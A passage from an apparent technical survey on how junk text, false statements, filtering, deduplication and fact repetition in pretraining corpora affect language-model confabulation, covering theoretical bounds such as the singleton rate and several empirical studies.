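Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the unfiltered sample. Every kind and amount they tried made the 15-million-parameter model worse. But adding shuffled documents eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when there were several times as many of them as normal documents. Only the model trained with the largest amount, eight times the original sample, had not yet overtaken the model trained on the original sample alone by the end of training. Most amounts of random invented words still did some harm, but less in larger models.

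They suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from junk separate from what it learns from normal text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. With enough capacity, the linear model can fit several kinds of data at once as well as any single model can, leaving only unavoidable noise. The proof assumes that the input always shows which kind of data it belongs to. A string of invented words meets this condition, but "The capital of France is" reads the same whether the next word is "Paris" or "Copenhagen". Unless the earlier text shows that the source is unreliable, more capacity doesn't help the model tell the two cases apart.

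Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similar tolerance of noise in 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models. When 5% of the training data was random tokens, loss on normal text rose by only 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%. They also used the models' internal features to classify texts by sentiment or topic. Accuracy averaged 71.2% for the model trained on clean text and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise.

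The results also illustrate why loss can be misleading. Random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary raised loss less than tokens from the whole vocabulary, but average accuracy fell to 69.8%. This drop is weak evidence because it disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured memory for facts directly and found that junk did much more harm. They trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of information about birth dates, employers and other details each model stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when each appeared 100 times.

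Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every useful one. When each fact appeared 100 times, the model stored 20 times less useful information than a junk-free model that also saw each fact 100 times. More repetition narrowed the gap. Compared with that same junk-free model, the model trained with junk stored three times less when it saw each fact 300 times, and 1.3 times less when it saw each fact 1,000 times.

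Mohri and Ru may have seen so little harm partly because they measured loss over all tokens, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured only facts. If junk has a similar effect in real pretraining, a quality filter could reduce confabulation even if it removed no falsehoods, because a model that has stored someone's birthday is less likely to make one up. The filter would prevent errors of generalization rather than copied errors, and it would matter most for facts that appear too rarely for the model to learn them without it.

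Deleting the junk may not be necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful document, the shortfall in stored knowledge for facts that appeared 100 times fell from 20-fold to twofold. They compare this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The model learns during training which labels go with useful text, so developers don't have to tell it which sources are valuable.

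### Web pages that contradict the right answer

Whether removing falsehoods would help depends on how many there are. Mohri and colleagues argue that actively harmful text is fairly rare in Common Crawl, and they checked this for four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They searched for documents that matched keywords from the questions, then used the language model GPT-5 mini to classify each document by whether it supported the correct answer. The table shows the average number of documents in each category. The last column shows refuting documents as a share of those that either supported or refuted the answer.

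| Subject | Support | Refute | Related only | Unrelated | Refuting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 | 6.5% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 | 6.0% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 | 7.6% |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to one. That is encouraging, but the check was brief, and Mohri and colleagues deliberately chose subjects with rare keywords. Rare technical terms appear mostly in specialist writing, and few people spread rumors about medical genetics. The results are different for claims that people argue about. In the corpus that Jia and colleagues searched, for example, most of the documents that took a side on magnet therapy for arthritis supported it.

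The average also doesn't show whether falsehoods are concentrated in a few questions. An average of 0.14 refuting documents could mean one for every seven questions, or ten for one question in 70 and none for the others. In the second case, most of the documents that supported or refuted the answer to that question would probably be wrong. The counts also depend on GPT-5 mini's judgment, and a document it classed as merely related may still contain other false statements.

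### When a filter reduces false answers

Mohri and colleagues derive a condition under which filtering helps. They assume that a large, well-trained model answers a question by a kind of weighted vote, in which each training example counts toward its own answer and examples that resemble the question count more. The probability of an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.

Let *p* be the share that give the correct answer. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the correct examples and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, and let *r* = *b*/*a*. The correct share after filtering is:

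$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)r}$$

If only one answer is correct, the model's loss on the question is −log *p* before filtering and −log *p*′ afterward. The gain is the difference:

$$\text{gain}=-\log p+\log p'=-\log\big(p+(1-p)r\big)$$

The gain is positive only when *r* is less than 1, so the filter must keep a smaller fraction of the false statements than of the correct ones. For example, a filter that keeps 80% of the correct statements and 10% of the false ones has an *r* of 0.125. The table shows the share of wrong answers after filtering, for a model that samples its answers.

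| Wrong before filtering | *r* = 0.125 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 7.7% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 16% | 60% | 75% |

Filtering helps most where the corpus is often wrong. At *r* = 0.125, the gain is about 0.04 when 5% of the statements are wrong and 0.43 when 40% are. If the model always gives its most likely answer and all the wrong statements agree, a good filter can change the answer only in the last row, because the correct answer is already ahead in the other two. A filter with *r* = 2 would put the wrong answer ahead in the middle row.

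A filter that ignores truth has an *r* near 1 if false pages look about as good as true ones. *r* could be lower, since some false pages are also spam. It could be higher for a particular topic if the myths are in simple explanations and the corrections are in technical papers. Mohri and colleagues did not measure *r* for any of their filters, so their experiments don't show how quality filtering changes the share of false statements.

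Even a crude fact-checking filter could do better. The knowledge-graph check that Alber and colleagues used on medical answers passed about 8% of the harmful passages and 43% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on training text, *r*, the ratio of those two rates, would be about 0.19, and the filter would cut a 5% share of false text to about 1%.

The formula doesn't account for how much accurate text a filter deletes, because it depends only on the shares of right and wrong statements, not on how many remain. For rare facts, the number matters more. If every document had a 2.1% chance of surviving, as in DCLM-Baseline, a fact that appeared in ten documents would have an 81% chance of disappearing. With the 13% that the RefinedWeb rules keep, the chance would be 25%. Informative pages probably survive more often than spam, so these figures are too pessimistic for most facts. But when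 a filter does remove every mention of a fact, the model has to guess or abstain. Mohri and colleagues also note that very strict filters may keep almost none of the correct examples, which makes *r* large.

### Released models with different corpora

Another approach is to compare existing models trained on different kinds of text, as Li, Chen and colleagues did with three models. Falcon was trained mostly on web text (84% of its training data, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, 2023), Galactica mainly on scientific text, and GPT-NeoX on a diverse mixture. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and judged whether they were true. In a check on ChatGPT's responses, GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 91% of the time. The table shows the share of responses with at least one false statement.

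| Subject | Falcon 40B | Galactica 30B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 53% | 52% | 63% |
| Finance | 40% | 59% | 61% |
| Science | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| Education | 48% | 52% | 61% |
| Open domain | 62% | 52% | 62% |

Li, Chen and colleagues conclude from Galactica's lead over GPT-NeoX that scientific training data greatly reduces hallucination in science. But Falcon, which was trained mostly on web pages, did even better on science questions. Each subject had only about 200 questions, so a difference of less than ten points could be due to chance. The models also differ in size, and Falcon, the largest, had the lowest hallucination rate in three of the five subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues note that differences in data cleaning could have affected the results, and leave that question to later work.

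The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers. They also found that models could rank differently by the share of false statements within each response than by the share of responses with any falsehood, partly because some models write shorter answers. In education, for example, Galactica had the lowest share of false statements, 18%, compared with 23% for Falcon.

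Model size can have a large effect by itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same training data for both models, trillions of tokens focused on science, programming and general knowledge. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, the larger model answered 78.2% of the questions wrongly, the smaller one 91.4%, and OpenAI's o4-mini 75.0%. OpenAI attributes the two gpt-oss models' high rates to their small size. It doesn't say whether their training data included machine-written text, so we can't tell from these results how such text affects confabulation. Li, Fang and colleagues note that even developers who release their models often describe their training data only coarsely, which makes comparisons like these difficult.

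Microsoft disclosed much more about phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that its training mixture was 40% synthetic text, 15% web pages rewritten by a model, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources. They also checked accuracy more carefully than the makers of ordinary web filters do. For example, they had models revise their own drafts for factual accuracy, tested code and replaced unreliable answers with ones reached in several attempts.

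Despite this care, phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, while its predecessor phi-3 scored 7.6 and GPT-4o mini 9.9. These scores count correct answers, so they don't show how often each model gave a false one. Phi-4's later training also included examples meant to reduce hallucination, which may have made it decline to answer more often. Before that training, phi-4 scored only 0.7 points below phi-3 on TriviaQA, another test of factual recall, so the corpus probably explains only part of the difference on SimpleQA.

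The phi-4 experiments are more informative than the model's final score because they varied the training text more deliberately. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter test model entirely on synthetic text. It beat phi-3 on most benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When half of the training text was rewritten web pages, the deficit was 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. A carefully checked corpus can therefore still increase confabulation if it omits many of the facts people ask about.

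In smaller experiments, Abdin and colleagues compared rewritten web pages with the filtered originals, keeping the code, books and academic papers the same. A model trained on synthetic text and rewritten pages scored 3.7 points lower on TriviaQA than one trained on phi-4's final mixture, while a model trained on synthetic text and original pages scored 6.9 points higher. The version with rewritten pages did slightly better on average across all the benchmarks, mainly because of programming and mathematics. To improve the final model's knowledge, they kept some of the original web text, including pages selected for their factual content.

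## What a model gets wrong when its corpus contains no errors

Suppose that cleaning left a corpus in which every birthday is correct. Einstein's birthday appears many times, some people's appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's don't appear at all. A model trained on this corpus has no false birthdays to copy, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that it will still state some if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. The rate depends on how many facts the corpus mentions only once. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

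The proofs concern models that predict new text well, which is what pretraining rewards. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything, or only repeated sentences from the corpus, would never state a false birthday, but it would be bad at predicting new text.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, half of the test statements are valid and come from the same source as the corpus, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

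A model that does badly at this task must also write errors:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test statements it misjudges, |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. If the numbers of answers vary between questions, |*V*| is the largest number of valid answers and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong ones.

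The factor of two arises because valid statements make up half of the test and the errors share the other half equally. Accepting a false statement therefore adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the model's misjudgments. The model accepts only statements it would write with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the same statement adds at least twice as much to err. Valid statements that the model rejects have twice the share of the source text that they have of the test. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects the same total probability as they have in the source text. The valid ones can account for only a little of that, at most 1/|*E*| each, so the rest goes to false statements.

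For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes its misjudgment rate one half. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

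δ measures how much the model's output differs from the source text in the share made up of statements that the model accepts. If these statements make up 70% of the text but only 60% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by a small common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss as this factor changes, so δ should be close to zero once training has reached a minimum. The argument requires only that the model be flexible enough to make this adjustment. The model can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every string the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

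### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each has a single correct answer, and nobody can work it out from the others. For such facts, they prove that with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

*N* is the number of training examples, each a question and an answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of examples whose question the corpus answers only once. Min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the 2 above it is the number of valid answers. The term with *N* accounts for chance in which facts the corpus includes, and ln is the natural logarithm.

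The table applies the bound to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%. The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which describes a perfectly calibrated learning method with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, again with at least 99% probability.

| Training examples | Any method: false answers at least | Best-known calibrated method: at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no bound | 24.1% |
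| 1 million | 7.7% − δ | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% − δ | 20.0% |

The allowance for chance subtracts 11.8 points at one million examples and only 0.5 at one billion. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. This reflects the proof's cautious allowance and doesn't mean that small corpora are safer.

An estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 links the rate to birthdays that the corpus does contain. If we remove a random example from the corpus, there is a 20% chance that the rest won't give that person's birthday, because 20% of the examples are singletons. The next birthday from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone the corpus doesn't cover. With a million examples, this estimate has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance.

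The unavoidable false answers are therefore about people missing from the corpus, not the singletons. The method in the last column stores every birthday in the corpus, even those that appear only once, and guesses uniformly for everyone else. A calibrated model can't do much better. If the missing people's birthdays were drawn at random after training, the corpus and the model would be the same, so the model can't have learned to favor the right dates.

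The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a million mentions include 200,000 people once each and 40,000 people 20 times each, the rate is 20%, even though 83% of the people appear only once. The error rate is likewise an average over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the source text. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would get more false answers than the bound suggests.

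The original version by Kalai and Vempala did not include questions or abstention, and it made a larger correction for the number of false alternatives. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. The bound is more useful for facts with far more false alternatives, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. If half of the posts about such lunches appear only once, about half of the new posts a calibrated model writes should be made up.

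Publications are different because a paper's title usually appears in many places, including its authors' websites and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, or to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. When models do these things, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

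A larger corpus may not have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, no matter how large the sample gets. New text repeats some old facts but also adds new ones. The next section covers experiments that vary the singleton rate directly.

### Causes other than missing facts

A model can also make errors when its corpus contains the information needed to avoid them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, no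 matter how much correct text it was trained on.

Modern models have subtler limits of this kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Models like this one process text in tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

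A model can also make mistakes on questions unlike any in its training text. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may give the answer that fits more common questions about feathers and lead. Other tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, take too much computation for any method. These errors can occur without false statements in the corpus, so removing false statements wouldn't prevent them.

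Kalai and colleagues don't account for errors in the data in their theorems, but they say such errors should raise a model's error rate. For a rough estimate of the increase, suppose that 2% of the statements in a large birthday corpus are wrong, that the singleton rate is 20%, and that the model repeats true and false statements in the proportions it read them. About 80% of questions concern people in the corpus, so copied errors add about 1.6 percentage points to the 20 that come from questions about people missing from it. Correcting every false statement would remove the 1.6 points and leave the 20.

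If many more statements were wrong, correction would matter more. Deletion might not, because it can turn a copied error into a guess.

### Experiments with accurate text

The ideal learner in the theorem remembers everything it reads, but real models don't. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured how much models get wrong about facts in their training data. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, where each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, such as an album to one of its tracks. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on these entries alone, then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it supply the object. An answer counted as false if the resulting entry wasn't in the training data.

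Each entry appeared once per pass through the data, and the models needed at least 20 passes to come close to their lowest error rates. Developers usually train language models for one or a few passes. Hron and colleagues report that on the smallest dataset, with about 6.5 million entries, false answers about training facts still exceeded 5% after 100 passes. The largest model, trained for longest, reached about 5%. False text can't have caused these errors, and neither can missing facts, because the correct answer was in the training data word for word.

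Much of the remaining 5% came from sampling. When the same model always gave its most likely answer, the rate fell to about 1.5%. But some questions have several right answers, such as who wrote a co-authored paper, and the model left out more of them when it answered this way. Training a model of the same size on ten times as many entries, for the same number of passes, made it less accurate, because it had more to remember. Adding accurate text on new subjects can therefore increase confabulation about old ones, unless the model grows too.

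Every model was wrong at least half the time about facts it had not seen. The singleton bound might suggest an error rate closer to 100%, since nearly every fact in this dataset is a singleton. The rate was probably lower because some of the facts aren't arbitrary. A model can't infer an unseen birth date or track name from the data, but it can guess other entries from the kind of subject and relation. Ordinary text repeats many facts in different words, which Hron and colleagues expect would make them easier to learn.

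Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked at when false answers appear during training. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. All the biographies were consistent with one another, so the corpus contained no errors. The model went through three phases:

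1. It quickly learned how common each value was, for example how often a given university appeared, without linking it to anyone.
2. Its accuracy then stopped improving for a while. The more people there were, the longer this lasted. During this phase, the model was developing the internal mechanism for looking up an attribute by name.
3. It began to learn which attributes belonged to which people.

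Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who weren't in the training data. The best it could do for them was to base its predictions on how common each value was, as it did at the end of the first phase. But once it began to learn facts about people in the training data, it also began to give confident, wrong answers about the others, apparently as a side effect.

This is worse than the theorem requires. The ideal learner is also nearly always wrong about missing people's birthdays, but it gives every date the same low probability, so its probabilities would reveal that it was guessing. Zucchet's model spread probability much less evenly across the possible answers about unseen people. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers to distrust. Fine-tuning on the new people didn't easily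 solve the problem, because it quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid all the errors in the theorem by answering only when its corpus contains the answer. Suppose it gives the right date for everyone in the corpus and says "I don't know" for everyone else. It accepts all its own answers, but only about 80% of the source text matches them, because the other 20% gives dates for people who aren't in the corpus. Its δ is therefore about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and brings the lower bound to zero. In this example, the loss of calibration equals the reduction in false answers.

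Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. Pretraining discourages this behavior. If a model puts all its probability on "I don't know" where the source text gives a date, the loss is infinite. Later training can reward a model for declining to answer, though many tests still reward guessing.

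The training text could also teach a model to decline to answer. If people often wrote "I don't know" when asked for an obscure person's birthday, a calibrated model would do the same. The singleton rate counts only examples that give an answer, so more of these replies would lower it. But people rarely start a statement and then admit they don't know the rest. Adding admissions of ignorance to a corpus might therefore prevent false answers that removing falsehoods can't, provided the admissions concern facts the model lacks.

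Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. A model that gave 1 January as everyone's birthday would be badly calibrated and almost always wrong. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) linked hallucination instead to a model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They worked in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no questions or abstention. With an error-free corpus, every false statement is outside the training data, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

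Das and Srivastava's proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that the corpus gives no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. These assumptions fit facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not arithmetic, since a model that has learned addition can write a correct sum it has never read. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava removed the dependence on corpus size, so more text alone won't stop a model from making false statements if it keeps producing unseen statements at the same rate.

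Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough accurate training data and a suitable method, the probability of a false answer can be made as small as one likes. They were replying to a separate argument, from the theory of computation, that every model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can still have a tiny total probability if users rarely enter them.

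The method in their proof memorizes the answer to each question in the training data and returns an empty reply to any other question. With enough data, almost every question that users ask will already be there, so there are few missing facts and few singletons. The result is therefore compatible with the singleton bound, which applies to a corpus of a given size. But the amount of data the method needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Questions of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, would require more than 10<sup>30</sup> examples according to the formula in the proof.

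Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's work because, they say, it concerns training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. Kalai and Vempala actually assume that the two distributions are the same and that the corpus is merely finite. Suzuki and colleagues also note that their own result doesn't require every training answer to be right, as long as the most common answer to each question is. This agrees with the evidence from image classifiers.

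### Learning from contaminated examples

Another branch of theory concerns how many false examples a learner can tolerate, and uses a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this game, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a collection that the learner knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a valid string it hasn't seen. The learner wins if it eventually stops making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can win with any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

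This doesn't conflict with the singleton bound, because the learner chooses what to write. It doesn't have to state a particular person's birthday or match the frequencies of ordinary text, so it could succeed at generating English by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on.

*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) lets the opponent leave out valid strings and add false ones. It proves that a learner can still win with every countable collection if the fraction of false examples tends to zero, and that otherwise the learner fails with some collections. The fraction can tend to zero even with infinitely many false examples, for instance if the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on are false.

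The winning method ranks the candidate languages and demotes a language each time it fits the examples too poorly. The true language eventually stops losing rank, while any language that fits too poorly keeps falling. The learner then chooses strings that several top-ranked languages share, so it doesn't need to identify the true one.

A constant share of false examples can make this impossible. Suppose there are ten candidate languages, each containing every whole number except those ending in a particular digit, with a different digit for each language. The opponent reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. About 10% of these examples are false whichever language is the true one, so the learner can't tell the ten apart. Any number it produces is wrong for the language that excludes that number's last digit. More examples don't help, because the false ones keep arriving at the same rate.

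A learner that must also cover a fair share of the language tolerates less error. With only finitely many false or missing examples, it can still produce at least an eighth of the strings in any language from a countable collection, by one measure of coverage. If false examples never stop, this coverage is impossible for some collections, even when the fraction of false examples tends to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it becomes possible again if the opponent can't present difficult strings much too early. They suggest that ordering training text from easy to hard may help models cope with errors in web data.

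Web text probably contains a fairly steady share of false statements, so it isn't covered by the guarantee, which applies when that share shrinks toward zero. But the theorem concerns the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the collection and arranges the falsehoods to mislead. Scattered mistakes are usually easier to overcome. The theorem also counts a learner as failing if it keeps making mistakes, however rarely, which is a stricter standard than the usual one for language models. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows mistakes to continue at a limited rate, but it assumes that the opponent reveals only valid strings. Neither result predicts how often a model would give false answers if, say, 5% of the statements in its corpus were wrong.

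## Deduplication, pruning and how often each fact is repeated

The singleton bound links a model's false answers to how often each fact appears in its corpus. Deduplication and pruning change that frequency, so they can raise or lower confabulation even when the corpus contains no errors.

### Removing repeated text

Deduplication is now standard practice, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Lee, Ippolito and colleagues made an early case for it in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). In C4, a collection of filtered web text, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas 61,036 times. They wrote a program that finds passages of at least 50 tokens repeated word for word across documents and deletes the extra copies. It removed 7.18% of C4's tokens. A second program compares whole documents and deletes near-copies. It flagged 3.04% of the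 documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in a collection of news articles, where many sites had run the same story.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4, and generated 100,000 unprompted passages from each. After one pass through the training data, 1.926% of the tokens from the model trained on the original text were in runs of 50 or more copied from that data. The share was 0.189% for one deduplicated version and 0.138% for the other, at least ten times lower.

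Measuring how much a model copies does not test its truthfulness, because a copied passage may be true, and a model that stops copying may write something false instead. Lee and colleagues counted all copying as undesirable and did not study the drawbacks of deduplication. They note that some tasks, such as answering questions without looking anything up, require memorization.

Removing near-copies can also delete facts. The second program matched the Wikipedia pages for two different Hum Awards because both follow the same template. Deleting either page would remove any winners listed only on that page.

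Repetition also helps a model remember what a passage says. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. The share they completed rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises faster than its number of copies. Both results concern exact wording, but the pattern for facts is similar, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models answer questions about a person or thing more accurately when more training documents mention it.

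*FictionalQA* (2025) cites studies in which too much repetition made models worse and careful deduplication often improved them overall. Reworded mentions of a fact usually survive deduplication, although *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that more capable models learn much the same thing from a paraphrase as from an exact copy.

### Varying the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026), Miao and Kearns tested how the singleton rate affects false statements. Their simplest experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training example was a true film record with six items: an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year.

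To control the singleton rate, they drew the number of copies of each record from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then drew 10,000 examples from the resulting pool. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could produce anything from a sample that repeated nearly every record to one in which nearly every record appeared once.

The share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%, as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. A bigram model can produce a false record by joining parts of two true ones. For example, if two films have the same director, the model may start with the cast of one and finish with the year of the other.

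The singleton bound for a perfectly calibrated model would be close to 100% at the top of this range. The observed 50% is possible because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which must have been about 50 percentage points or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

Every sample had 10,000 examples, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different films. The models trained on the samples with the lowest rates probably made fewer false statements partly because they had fewer films to confuse. In effect, the experiment compared samples that often repeated the same films with samples that rarely mentioned a film twice.

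A developer can't get the same benefit by copying documents. Duplicating an entire corpus would bring its singleton rate to zero, but the model would learn nothing about the people missing from it. The bound assumes the examples are drawn independently from the same source, so it wouldn't apply to the duplicated corpus. For the same reason, deduplication doesn't add to the errors the theorem describes. Reducing 30 copies of an obituary to one makes the birthday in it a singleton but removes no one from the corpus. The risk is that a real model will fail to remember a date it has seen only once.

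Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on biographies of invented people, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured false statements in biographies the models wrote freely, and tested whether the models could complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". The models learned faster, made fewer false statements and completed more prompts correctly when the singleton rate was lower.

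### Repeating a few examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce false statements without changing the singleton rate. They trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, normally for the first two thirds of training and then with a random 5% of the examples repeated ten times each. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%. In some of the bigram experiments, counting about 6% of the examples twice halved the rate of false statements.

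Repetition lowers the share of false statements by making the model overconfident about a few facts. Suppose that 80% of a calibrated model's free writing repeats facts from its training data, and that the other 20% consists of statements about unfamiliar people, nearly all of them false. Out of every 100 statements, 5% of the training facts account for 4. If those facts are given ten times their former weight, they have a weight of 40, while the other training facts still have 76 and the false statements still have 20. The false share falls to 20/136, or about 15%.

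The repeated facts now make up 29% of the output instead of 4%, far more than their share of the source text. That mismatch is miscalibration, and the bound allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors. But the model has learned nothing new, and it would be as likely as before to make something up if a user asked about an unfamiliar person, because repetition only changed which subjects it wrote about.

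The results for T5-Small fit this explanation. After the repetition began, the model's error rate on prompts fell slightly and then settled near its earlier level. With ordinary training, the model kept improving on the prompts, but the rate of false statements in its free writing stayed higher than with repetition.

The effect was much smaller in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of most current language models. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, and repeating them at the end increased them. In T5, early repetition made no lasting difference. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models.

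Miao and Kearns report a significant reduction in false statements in six of the eight configurations they tested, with *p* below 0.01. But the tests they describe compare miscalibration at different confidence levels before and after the repetition, not the rates of false statements. The evidence for the 40% reduction is therefore weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

They also warn that a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts, and that too much repetition could make it worse at applying rules. For example, a model that has memorized "17 + 38 = 55" might be worse at adding other numbers. They did not test this.

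Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found evidence of a related drawback. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized them. Models trained on data with higher singleton rates found more of these answers. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

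Discoveries and confabulations both lie outside the training data, so a model that avoids unfamiliar statements will produce fewer of each. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if a fraction γ of a model's plausible new statements are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement. At γ = 0.1, it makes one discovery for every nine false statements. The trade-off between avoiding confabulations and making discoveries matters for questions with a pattern to find, but not for facts such as birthdays, where new guesses are almost always wrong.

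### When a filter removes accurate text

Quality filters and fact-checking programs also change how often each fact appears in a corpus, because they delete some accurate passages by mistake. Suppose a filter removes every false passage but also drops 20% of the accurate ones at random. If two accurate passages state a fact, both survive 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), only one survives 32% of the time, and neither survives 4% of the time.

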